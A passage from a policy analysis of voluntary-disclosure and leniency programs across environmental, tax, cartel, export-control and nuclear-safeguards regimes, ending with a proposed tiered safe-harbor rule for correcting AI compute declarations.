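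These terms include two of the safeguards against late disclosure that BIS and OFAC lack: a deadline of a fixed number of days from discovery and a requirement that the firm give up its gain.

By October 1999, the EPA reported that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But of the 600 violations featured in a 1998 agency newsletter, 511 came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The other 89 were failures to have plans for preventing diesel spills.

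Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore examined the agency's case files from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the roughly 3,400 self-disclosed violations, but only 17 percent of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Most of the remaining 83 percent involved things like illegal discharges into water. GTE and a few other large cases do not explain the gap, since more than 70 percent of disclosed cases still concerned reporting when each was counted once, by its first violation.

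A missing report can be serious if it conceals a dangerous chemical, so they also compared fines, using the EPA's figures before any reduction for disclosure. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, against $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court. For most of the provisions that companies most often disclosed violating, the disclosed violations were milder than those the EPA found itself. For example, the average fine for failing to submit certain chemical reports was $13,103 when a company came forward and $19,845 when the agency found the failure.

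This doesn't prove that companies were hiding their worst pollution. Inspectors choose where to look, and they may have spent little time on missing paperwork even if it was very common. The policy also excludes violations involving serious harm, which keeps some grave violations out of the disclosed group. The EPA, like BIS, could not count the violations that companies found but did not report.

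### Taking back the gain draws small cases

Another possible explanation is the design of the fine. A company that discloses under the EPA's policy avoids the gravity component but must give up what it gained from the violation. If it stays silent, it may escape detection and keep that gain. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that when the policy waives the whole gravity component, disclosure pays only if that component's share of the total fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection.

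GTE's gain from not reporting its batteries was $52,264, while the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the fine. Disclosure was worthwhile if the company saw more than about a 2 percent chance of discovery. If a factory saved so much by not replacing its pollution filters that its gain made up half the fine, disclosure would be worthwhile only if it thought discovery was more likely than not.

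A rule like this would divide export-control violations in the same way. A company that miscounted its servers would have no gain to give up by disclosing, while a distributor that sold servers to a forbidden buyer at a high margin would have good reason to stay silent.

Companies may have had other reasons to report minor violations. Some environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters, and a company that admits to illegal emissions gives them evidence, while a corrected paperwork failure is much harder to sue over. Paperwork failures may also cost less to find. Or a company might disclose hundreds of trivial violations to look cooperative and distract the agency from a serious one. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest testing for this kind of distraction by announcing, in selected areas, that disclosure will not affect a company's chance of inspection. If disclosures of minor violations then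 fell, some of the earlier ones were probably meant to distract the agency.

### Whether disclosers deserve less scrutiny

The decoy explanation makes sense only if officials inspect disclosers less. Changing inspections in response to disclosure was not official policy, but it seems to have happened. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a firm was policing itself and moved enforcement resources elsewhere.

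They also found that this trust was mostly deserved, since firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. These firms may have decided to improve before they disclosed anything, so the program did not necessarily cause the change. An agency can still use disclosure to decide whom to inspect, because it identifies the firms that are improving.

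In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. But both effects were clear only among facilities with clean records, and there was no evidence of either among those with worse histories. Officials seem to have been fairly good at deciding whom to trust, though a company with a clean record could still have used the reduced scrutiny to hide a serious violation.

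Enforcement also affects who comes forward. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had recently visited them, if the agency had recently taken action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer attention. This supports the models, since a recent inspection makes the next one easier to imagine. But some of these disclosures may have been late confessions. The data would not distinguish a facility that honestly corrected a violation it found because an inspection made it look harder from one that had known about its violation for years.

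Supervision matters after the disclosure too. *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, described research on hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Short told the magazine that firms kept their promises to police themselves under certain conditions, and that monitoring was more effective than warnings. If BIS relaxed its checks on every exporter that disclosed, it might lose the improvement in compliance that justified relaxing them.

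### Taxpayers and hidden accounts

Tax amnesties have often had smaller effects than their supporters hoped or their critics feared. In *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, Alm and Beck (1993) followed tax data over time around Colorado's 1985 amnesty and concluded that a typical amnesty was unlikely to raise much new revenue or to damage compliance. A study of one state over time can show whether the trend changed, but it can't easily separate the amnesty's effect from the effects of other events in the same months.

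Amnesties may affect behavior through several channels at once. In *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) designed a field experiment with the Dominican Republic's tax authority around four of them: information, people's willingness to pay tax, their expectations and deterrence. These channels can work against each other. An amnesty could clear up a taxpayer's confusion about what is owed but also lead the taxpayer to expect another amnesty in a few years.

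Offshore bank accounts are a closer comparison for deliberate export violations, because people who hide money abroad usually do so knowingly. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) used American tax records to study what happened after the Internal Revenue Service began a campaign against hidden accounts in 2008. Many people started to report accounts they had not reported before. Most of them did so outside the official disclosure programs and never admitted that they had broken the law, so the government got correct information from then on but no explanation of earlier years.

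Langenmayr (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, examined whether the prospect of a lower penalty encourages people to evade taxes. In theory it should, because evaders can expect to pay less if they later come forward. Langenmayr tested this using the introduction of the American offshore disclosure program in 2009 and found that evasion increased. In Langenmayr's model, however, the government still gained revenue overall, because disclosures brought in more than it lost to the additional evasion.

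The two findings are compatible. Pressure from investigators can push existing evaders to come forward while the promise of leniency tempts others to start evading. The two effects are hard to measure separately because the campaign and the program started within about a year of each other.

Langenmayr's favorable conclusion about tax disclosure is less reassuring for export controls. A tax authority repairs most of the harm when it recovers the missing money with interest, but BIS cannot bring back a diverted AI chip by collecting a penalty. Even a small increase in deliberate violations could therefore outweigh a large increase in disclosures.

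### Detecting cartels after the 1993 reform

The United States rewrote its leniency policy for cartels in 1993. Nobody knows how many cartels exist, and studies of export enforcement face the same problem with violations. In a 2009 study of the 1993 reform, Miller inferred the number of cartels from changes in how many the authorities discovered.

Suppose the authorities usually uncover 20 cartels a year, and leniency makes existing cartels easier to find. Discoveries should then jump, perhaps to 30. If leniency also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below 20, because fewer cartels are left to find. A lasting jump would suggest better detection with little deterrence, and a fall without an earlier jump might mean only that the authorities had become less active.

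According to Bigoni and colleagues, Miller (2009) found that the American reform significantly increased both detection and deterrence, while Brenner (2009) found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its own program in 1996. The American policy promised the first qualifying firm that it would escape prosecution, while the first European version left much more to officials' discretion. That difference may explain the results, and if so, it counts against BIS's preference for discretion. But this compares only two programs, and other changes in enforcement during those years could also have affected how many cartels came to light.

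Miller's method would be hard to apply to BIS because BIS keeps adding products and companies to its controls. The method works best when the rules stay the same, because then a change in discoveries reflects a change in behavior.

### How many other people know

Evidence from cartels has very little bearing on a firm that mistypes a customer's name in its screening software. That firm may be the only party that ever has reason to notice the mistake, and it has no partner who might report it first. The EPA's program is a much better guide, and firms mostly disclosed small violations under it.

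A diversion scheme usually involves several parties. Suppose an American seller thinks BIS has a 10 percent chance of discovering an illegal sale on its own. A supplier, a freight company and a foreign distributor also know about the sale, and each has a 20 percent chance of telling BIS, independently of the others. The chance that the sale comes to light rises to about 54 percent, without BIS hiring any more agents. A 50 percent penalty discount for self-disclosure, which was not worth taking at 10 percent, becomes worthwhile.

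The existing timing rules would create something like the race among cartel members to report first, because the seller can no longer get disclosure credit once the freight company has told BIS and the bureau has opened an inquiry. But the benefit of coming first is smaller than in a cartel, since BIS offers a discount to any firm that discloses in time instead of a full pardon to the first. The other parties may also have no reason to race. A distributor that BIS cannot reach gains little from a lower American penalty, and a buyer in China that wants more chips has a strong reason to protect its supplier.

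An employee who knows about a forbidden sale, such as an engineer, may report it, just as a partner might. The Justice Department allows for this with its 120-day exception, which protects a company whose employee reported first. A report is less likely if only one or two people know about the sale.

Servers are also harder to inspect than factories because they can cross a border in a few days, while a factory stays where an EPA inspector can visit it without notice. If companies disclose mainly after an inspector has visited, an agency with few people abroad should expect fewer disclosures from the places where diversion happens.

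These studies also did not include any cases of a government admitting a violation to another government or to an international body. States do not usually pay fines for a wrong declaration, and the officials who decide whether to correct one may be protecting a military secret rather than a profit. The experiments on individuals might offer some evidence of how a particular minister would feel, but we cannot use them to predict what a cabinet would do.

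### How to test the export-control programs

BIS and OFAC may already have the records needed for a better test. When BIS removed its penalty caps in September 2024, disclosure became much more valuable for large shipments and less valuable for many small ones. If companies respond to discounts, disclosures of large violations should have risen relative to disclosures of small ones. A general change in BIS's enforcement, such as more agents, would tend to affect both groups, so it would largely cancel out in the comparison. But quarterly reports of minor violations would make small disclosures harder to count.

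OFAC's schedule allows an even sharper test. For a $9,900 transaction in a non-egregious case, the base penalty is $10,000 without disclosure and $4,950 with it, a reduction of about half. For a $10,100 transaction, OFAC rounds the penalty without disclosure up to $25,000, while the penalty with disclosure is $5,050, a reduction of 80 percent. If the size of the discount affects disclosure, OFAC should receive noticeably more disclosures of transactions just above $10,000 than of those just below.

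Researchers could make this comparison without knowing how many violations go unreported, because there is no obvious reason why illegal payments of $10,100 would be more common than illegal payments of $9,900. The comparison would be less clear for companies that disclose dozens of payments of different sizes at once, so researchers would have to examine those cases separately. They would also need the transaction values from disclosures that ended without a penalty, which OFAC does not routinely publish.

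## How nuclear inspectors treated late disclosures by South Korea and Libya

Governments have also corrected their own wrong declarations, and two cases from nuclear safeguards are well documented. In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons program. The next year South Korea admitted to undeclared experiments with uranium and plutonium. Both countries disclosed late, but neither faced sanctions for what it admitted.

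The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Every other member must declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as the IAEA's *Legally Bound* explains, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. States that accept an "additional protocol" must declare more activities and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" to the UN Security Council. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six states that the Board has reported since 1991 and finds it surprising that "non-compliance" still has no accepted definition. The Board therefore has considerable freedom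 to decide whether a violation counts as non-compliance.

### What South Korea admitted, and when

South Korea's additional protocol took effect on February 19, 2004. On August 23, with its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, power-reactor fuel contains a few percent, and weapons uranium typically contains about 90 percent.

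The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent and the highest was 77 percent. Their institute's president had authorized the work, and about 14 scientists took part. The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

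South Korean scientists had also separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, in 1982, from a small fuel assembly that contained about 0.7 grams of it. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium enough for one weapon, according to Rauf (2026). South Korea's enriched uranium weighed 1/125,000 of the uranium threshold and was, on average, far below weapon grade. Its plutonium weighed less than 1/10,000 of the plutonium threshold. But a laboratory that has done either on a tiny scale has learned something about doing it on a larger one.

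The August letter reflects better on the government than the longer history does. Taken alone, the letter looks like an honest correction, because the government reported the laser experiments about two months after it says it discovered them.

| Undeclared activity | What inspectors had already done | When South Korea admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium separation, 1982** | Found traces in November 1997; raised the matter in December 1999 and asked for an explanation in December 2003 | March 31, 2004 |
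| **Laser enrichment, 2000** | Asked to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and was refused; visited in March 2004 but could not take samples | August 23, 2004 |
| **Production of 154 kg of uranium metal, 1980s** | Began tracing the uranium used in the laser experiments | During inspections that began on August 30, 2004 |
| **Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981** | Asked about it after finding published information | By October 21, 2004 |

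The laser experiments were the only activity that South Korea disclosed without being asked about it directly, and even then it had twice turned inspectors away. As late as March 2004, it was still assuring the IAEA that its laser program used no nuclear material, and it told inspectors that they could take samples only after it had filed its declaration under the protocol. Environmental samples had already exposed the plutonium work, so officials had good reason to expect that samples from the laser center would expose the enrichment.

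This timing fits both a late confession and the government's account, in which preparing a much wider declaration led officials to ask the institute questions they had never asked before. The institute's president knew about the experiments all along, but the IAEA's report does not establish whether any minister did.

If the IAEA had used BIS's timing test, the plutonium admission would have come too late, because inspectors already had evidence and had begun an inquiry. The laser disclosure might have qualified, because inspectors were curious about the center but apparently had no evidence that anyone there had enriched uranium.

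### Why the Board did not refer South Korea

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told the Board in September 2004 that South Korea's unreported work was "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed in a chair's statement on November 26, published by the IAEA (2004), but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and "active cooperation". The Board did not pass a resolution, make a finding of non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

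South Korea cooperated after August by letting inspectors interview scientists, take samples and put seals on the dismantled equipment, and by filing the missing reports. It did not produce operating records for the plutonium experiment, and officials said those records no longer existed.

Peter Jenkins, who represented Britain on the IAEA Board, later explained its reasoning in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. By his account, members mainly considered whether a violation had implications for international peace and security. They accepted the South Korean government's assurance that it had not known of the violations, and they saw no evidence that it had wanted the capacity to make weapons.

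Politics also mattered in South Korea's case. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) describes a divided US administration, in which the State Department's Korea desk and others did not want an ally treated like Iran. South Korea, which was taking part in talks over North Korea's nuclear program, lobbied hard in Washington against a referral. ElBaradei included the enrichment in his report, although South Korea had pressed him to leave it out, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009).

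In its report for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. That supports the Board's view that the case was not dangerous, although the Board did not have this evidence in 2004.

### Libya's renunciation

Libya announced on December 19, 2003 that it would eliminate its programs for making banned weapons. It had been negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain for months, and their specialists had already visited more than ten sites. In October, during the talks, Western governments had stopped a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The United States and Britain had not told the IAEA about the site visits, and two days after the announcement its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, berated their intelligence officers for this.

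Libya's violations were much more serious than South Korea's. Libya had spent more than a decade trying to develop uranium enrichment and had acquired documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge* reports that only two had arrived, along with many parts. It had also imported uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, without declaring it.

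Once Libya decided to disclose, it held back very little. Inspectors toured nine locations before the end of December, and Libya agreed to act as if an additional protocol were already in force. It also agreed to send its weapons documents and most of its undeclared enrichment equipment to the United States. The IAEA insisted on keeping these under seal until it had checked Libya's account against them.

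The Board passed its resolution on March 10, 2004, and Annan (2004) forwarded it to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The Board formally found Libya in non-compliance but asked ElBaradei to report the matter "for information purposes only". In the same sentence, it commended Libya for acting to remedy the violations.

The Board had used this formula once before, for Romania in 1992. The formula can't stop the Security Council from acting on a report. But the Council's five permanent members also sit on the Board, so Libya could infer that none of them planned to use the report against it. Findlay writes that Libya, with Iraq in mind, wanted reassurance that no Council member would treat a referral as grounds for military action.

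The Council took up the matter on April 22 in a four-minute meeting. Its president read out a statement welcoming Libya's decision, and the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya's Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004) reproduces the statement in full. Individual governments gave Libya larger rewards, several of which *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists. The United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya in April 2004 and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, and France agreed to cooperate with Libya on civilian nuclear energy.

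### The two cases side by side

| | South Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | 4 years after the laser experiments and 22 after the plutonium experiment | After more than a decade of violations and months of secret talks |
| **Prior suspicion** | IAEA inspectors had found plutonium traces and asked to see the laser center | Western governments had intercepted centrifuge parts |
| **Gravity** | Laboratory quantities; no evidence that the government wanted weapons | Admitted weapons program, with weapon design documents |
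| **Access** | Refused visits and sampling at first; cooperated actively from August 2004 | Unrestricted from December 2003 |
| **Political ties** | US ally | Long hostile to the United States and Britain, then reconciling with both |
| **Board's response** | Statement of "serious concern" | Finding of non-compliance, report for information, commendation |

South Korea obstructed inspectors for longer than Libya did after Libya's announcement, yet it avoided a formal finding of noncompliance. The simplest explanation is that Libya's violations were more serious, because the Board could not have called a weapons program a reporting failure. The Board did not discuss in either text how quickly the government came forward after learning of the violations.

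### Leniency for openness, or for friends?

The argument for leniency is that it shapes what other governments expect to happen if they disclose. If South Korea had ended up before the Security Council alongside Iran, another state that found old experiments in its records might have decided not to disclose them. According to Findlay, governments reasoned similarly about Libya, thinking that Iran might follow if Libya visibly gained from returning to compliance. Jenkins adds that discretion lets the Board give a state the benefit of the doubt and leaves room for diplomacy.

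The Board has been much less forgiving of a state that shuts inspectors out. Iran, whose nuclear facilities had come under military attack, restricted access to most of its nuclear sites for more than a year, according to FDD (2026). In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when the Board considered South Korea's case, thought the decision set "an unfortunate precedent". In his view, years of undeclared work on enrichment and plutonium, followed by refusals that looked like concealment, plainly amounted to non-compliance. He also objected to excusing violations because the quantities were small. Iran had tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, an amount the Board had not considered trivial. Iran later exploited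 such inconsistencies to argue that its own referral had no legal basis.

Goldschmidt accepts that the cases differed, since inspectors found no sign of military involvement in South Korea. Political friendship can't be the whole explanation, because Libya was not on friendly terms with the governments that commended it.

A third case, Egypt, is stronger evidence against the idea that the Board was rewarding disclosure. In 2004 IAEA staff noticed signs of undeclared Egyptian nuclear work in scientific publications. Egypt cooperated after they raised the matter. In 2005 the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance, as with South Korea. Egypt had not come forward first, so the Board seems to have been rewarding cooperation after the inspectors' questions began. Unlike OFAC, it gave no extra credit for disclosure. A government that expects the same treatment either way has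 little reason to disclose before inspectors ask.

Goldschmidt proposed that the Board find South Korea non-compliant after all, praise its cooperation and report it to the Security Council for information only. Jenkins defended the Board but agreed that a formal finding in 2004 would have been "systemically helpful". Goldschmidt's proposal looks like the better course, because it would put the violation on record without imposing a sanction. It would still have embarrassed South Korea, which fought hard to avoid a referral because it did not want to be equated with North Korea and Iran. Another government might stay silent to avoid the same embarrassment.

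### Penalizing a firm and penalizing a state

BIS can tell a company that disclosure will halve its maximum fine, but the IAEA cannot impose fines. If a state fails to remedy its non-compliance, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance, as Fisher (2023) notes, but only the Security Council or individual governments can impose economic sanctions. Rewards also come from governments. The Board could commend Libya, but only the United States could lift American sanctions, and that relief rewarded Libya for ending its other weapons programs as well as for correcting its nuclear declaration.

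The members of the IAEA's Board of Governors are governments, and some are allies, rivals or trading partners of the accused state, whereas the officials who judge a company are supposed to have no stake in the result. The Board also has to consider that a state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in January 2003, and that inspectors may then lose access. A company that wants to keep selling American chips can't withdraw from American law in the same way.

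The two systems also treat ignorance differently. Companies face strict liability, but the Board treated the South Korean government's ignorance as a reason for leniency, even though the experiments took place at the country's own nuclear research institute. This makes sense for judging whether a country wants a bomb, but it gives ministers a reason to avoid finding out what their scientists are doing, much as corporate liability can discourage a firm from auditing itself. However, South Korea did dismiss staff and create a new oversight body afterward, according to ElBaradei.

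### Whether leniency prompted the disclosures

These two cases don't show whether the prospect of lenient treatment prompted either disclosure. No IAEA rule had promised leniency, and both countries had other reasons to disclose. South Korea faced a new legal duty to declare more and the near certainty of sampling. Libya had lost a shipment, wanted sanctions lifted and feared an attack. The two countries also differed in the gravity of their violations, the access they gave and their alliances, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

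It is just as hard to tell whether the leniency encouraged other governments to come forward. Syria refused inspectors access to several suspected sites in 2008, four years after Libya's warm reception, and the Board reported it in 2011. But one refusal is weak evidence about governments that may have corrected smaller errors without attracting attention. According to Jenkins, the IAEA's safeguards department handles far more violations than it brings to the Board in a special report, and it mentions them, if at all, in an annual report on how safeguards are working. The full version goes only to member states. Outsiders therefore find these routine corrections as hard to study as the disclosures that BIS closes with a warning letter, even though the corrections would be the best guide to how states behave when they find an ordinary mistake.

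## Would a safe harbor work for AI compute declarations?

A safe harbor would probably work well for counting errors and badly for secret training runs. No government is known to have tried one for compute declarations, so this prediction is based on analogies with export, customs, pollution and nuclear rules. Firms must already file some reports about AI chips with the US government, and these suggest where errors would arise and what a firm would risk by correcting them.

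### Chip reports that firms already owe

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026, also covers ordinary chip sales. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a license, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must submit the reports.

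Because the exemption depends on the reports, a clerical mistake could be expensive. Suppose an exporter sends 5,000 chips worth $150 million to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia and forgets to report the shipment. Under a literal reading of the rule, the shipment would lose its exemption, and the exporter would have shipped without a required license. If it disclosed this, BIS could still fine it up to $75 million in a non-egregious case, even though the chips went to the right buyer. The fine would probably be far smaller, since BIS's guidelines let it consider whether it would have granted a license. But the exporter can't be sure of that when it decides whether to come forward.

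The rule also sets a deadline for data centers that were already providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centers do not need a license for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products.

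This window only gives data centers time to get permission for future service. It is not an amnesty for past service, and lawyers disagree about whether that service broke any rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated that position in 2014. But Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served these customers remotely. An operator that applies for a license therefore tells BIS whom it has been serving without knowing how BIS will treat that service, so it might prefer to end the contract quietly instead.

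BIS has been more lenient about chips that are already installed. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), its May 2026 guidance does not, "until further notice", require data centers to stop using chips they may have received without a valid license. This spares innocent operators a sudden shutdown, but it also lets operators that knew about the missing license keep using the chips for now.

Chip designers have a separate reporting duty under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a factory exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes it is a restricted data-center chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an "approved" or "authorized" designer to attest that the chip's performance is below the limits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for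 Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains that authorized designers must agree to give certain information to the factory, which reports it to BIS every quarter. A designer that lies must therefore deceive the company that made the chip.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the start of that limit to December 31, 2026. The November rule then narrowed these options for designers in places where receiving AI chips requires a license.

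These duties apply when companies make and sell chips. A compute declaration would cover all the chips an operator holds, including those it bought years ago, and possibly what it does with them.

### What parties would declare and how others would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for checking such declarations. The plan covers agreements between states, and only for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Parties would report which models they trained or ran on these chips, and with what data and code. For example, if an agreement required safety tests before a model's release, inspectors would need to know that the model they were testing was the one the party had trained.

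Inspectors would have to check that the declared work happened as described and that there was no undeclared work. The second task is harder because it means accounting for everything that known data centers do and also looking for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this:

- Security features inside the chips could record traces of their activity.
- Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
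- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs of computing.
- Whistleblower programs could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies could collect their own evidence.

Inspectors also have reason to want prompt corrections, because they check the declared chip count against electricity use. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, and each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. At full load they would draw 150 megawatts. If the meters show 180 megawatts, the extra 30 could come from 20,000 undeclared accelerators. But if the discrepancy comes from a database error in the declared count, inspectors may waste weeks on it.

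Most of the technical checks are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the methods based on chips and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could begin sooner because they need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A site with 20,000 accelerators needs technicians, electricians and network engineers, any of whom might report a violation. The risk of being reported gives a dishonest operator a reason to confess first, if confessing brings some benefit.

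Baker and colleagues' summary does not include a procedure for amending a declaration. The closest topic in their framework is how to act on ambiguous findings, which they cover in an appendix. They also suggest that if a party refuses to cooperate with inspectors, others could presume it has broken the agreement, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. An agreement could treat failure to correct a known error the same way.

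### Three corrections by one operator

Consider three invented cases in which an operator declares 100,000 accelerators on January 1 and later changes the figure.

In March, staff recount the accelerators by scanning every serial number and find only 98,700 that work. The earlier count included 900 failed units that technicians had removed and 400 duplicate entries from a database merger. The operator files the lower figure within a week.

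An operator that had sold 900 working accelerators to a smuggler could give the same explanation, so an overstatement that seems to have gained the operator nothing may not be harmless. Even a small percentage can matter. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, scores nearly 16,000 on the performance measure in BIS's November rule, so about 760 of them exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million.

Inspectors can check the explanation easily. The suppliers' records should list 99,600 serial numbers, which would confirm the 400 duplicates. The operator should also be able to produce the 900 failed accelerators or receipts from whoever recycled them. If 90 of the 900 were missing, inspectors who checked for 29 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only nine were missing, they would need to check for about 250 to have the same chance.

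On September 1, the operator receives notice of an October inspection. On September 8, it amends its declaration to add 6,000 accelerators at a site it leases, explaining that it and its landlord had each expected the other to declare them.

That could easily be true. BIS's November rule, for example, puts one of its licensing duties on the data center's "owner, operator", or any "other party making the transfer". But managers who deliberately omitted the site would also want to declare it before the inspectors arrived.

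The new figure also doesn't account for past use. Between January 1 and September 8, those 6,000 accelerators could have provided 36 million accelerator-hours (6,000 accelerators for 250 days). The operator should have to show what it used them for. If its billing and job records show that ordinary customers rented them, the omission did little damage.

**The hidden training run.** The operator secretly runs another 20,000 accelerators for 120 days to train a model. After the training ends, but before anyone asks about the extra accelerators, it raises its declaration to 120,000.

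The hidden accelerators have now provided 57.6 million accelerator-hours. If each averaged 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, the training took about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about eight times the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024.

The operator corrected its declaration only when it no longer needed to keep the accelerators secret. The new count is correct, and inspectors can now visit the accelerators, but the operator still has the model it trained. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, a copy takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive.

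An ordinary discount would reward that choice. At a rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the hidden computing was worth about $115 million. If the model is worth $1 billion to the operator, the scheme is profitable even with the full fine of $200 million, and halving the fine adds $100 million to the profit. A rule for compute declarations therefore has to address what the operator did with its undeclared chips as well as how many it had.

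### A tiered rule

The design below is an original proposal that combines features of existing programs. No authority has tested it for compute declarations, and its figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Relief from the penalty | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| **Small error**, at most 2% of the declared total and 2,000 accelerators, corrected within 30 days of discovery | No penalty | Serial numbers, and access to the chips or proof of their disposal |
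| **Larger error**, corrected within 30 days of discovery | 85% | The same, plus records of how it used any undeclared chips |
| **Later correction** of an error of any size | Falls by 10 percentage points a month, to a minimum of 25% | The same, plus evidence of when it found the error |
| **Correction after a routine inspection notice** | 25%, unless it proves that it found the error within the previous 30 days | The same |
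| **Correction after a specific query** about the site, chips or discrepancy | None for disclosure | Full answers to the query |
| **Hidden use** of undeclared chips | As above for the penalty, but the operator also loses its gain | Training records and every model it produced |

The operator would have to count its chips by serial number every quarter, and a named manager would certify the count. Otherwise, the operator could avoid the 30-day deadline by not looking for errors.

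Small errors bring the operator little or no gain, so forgiving them hardly weakens deterrence. The 30-day limit resembles the EPA's deadline for disclosure. The rule is stricter than the customs safe harbor for North American goods, because the operator would have to act both within 30 days of discovering the error and before any specific query.

#### Proving when the operator found the error

An operator that reports an error late could lie about when it discovered the error. The authority should therefore count the delay from the date of the wrong declaration, unless the operator proves that it learned of the error later. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records, as the Justice Department's promptness test does.

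An honest operator could meet that burden by running its stock records through a hash function every week. The function turns a file into a short string of characters, which the operator would deposit with the authority while keeping the file. If the operator later needed to prove what its records contained on August 20, it would hand over that week's file, and the authority would check that the file produced the deposited string. An altered file would produce a different string.

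This method would not reveal a conversation between two managers who kept the error out of the records. But to misstate the discovery date, managers would have to plan months ahead and keep the stock team from recording what it saw, which is harder than writing a misleading letter after an inspection notice arrives.

#### What the leased site would cost

Suppose the full penalty is $10,000 per undeclared accelerator, or $60 million for the 6,000 at the leased site. If the deposited records show that staff first noticed the omission on August 20, 19 days before the operator reported it, the operator pays $9 million. Without that proof, it receives only 25 percent relief and pays $45 million.

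Even at that price, reporting is slightly cheaper than staying silent if inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding the site, because silence would then cost $48 million on average. If the notice had asked about the leased site specifically, the operator would get no credit for disclosure. The authority could still reduce the penalty if the operator proved that its mistake was innocent.

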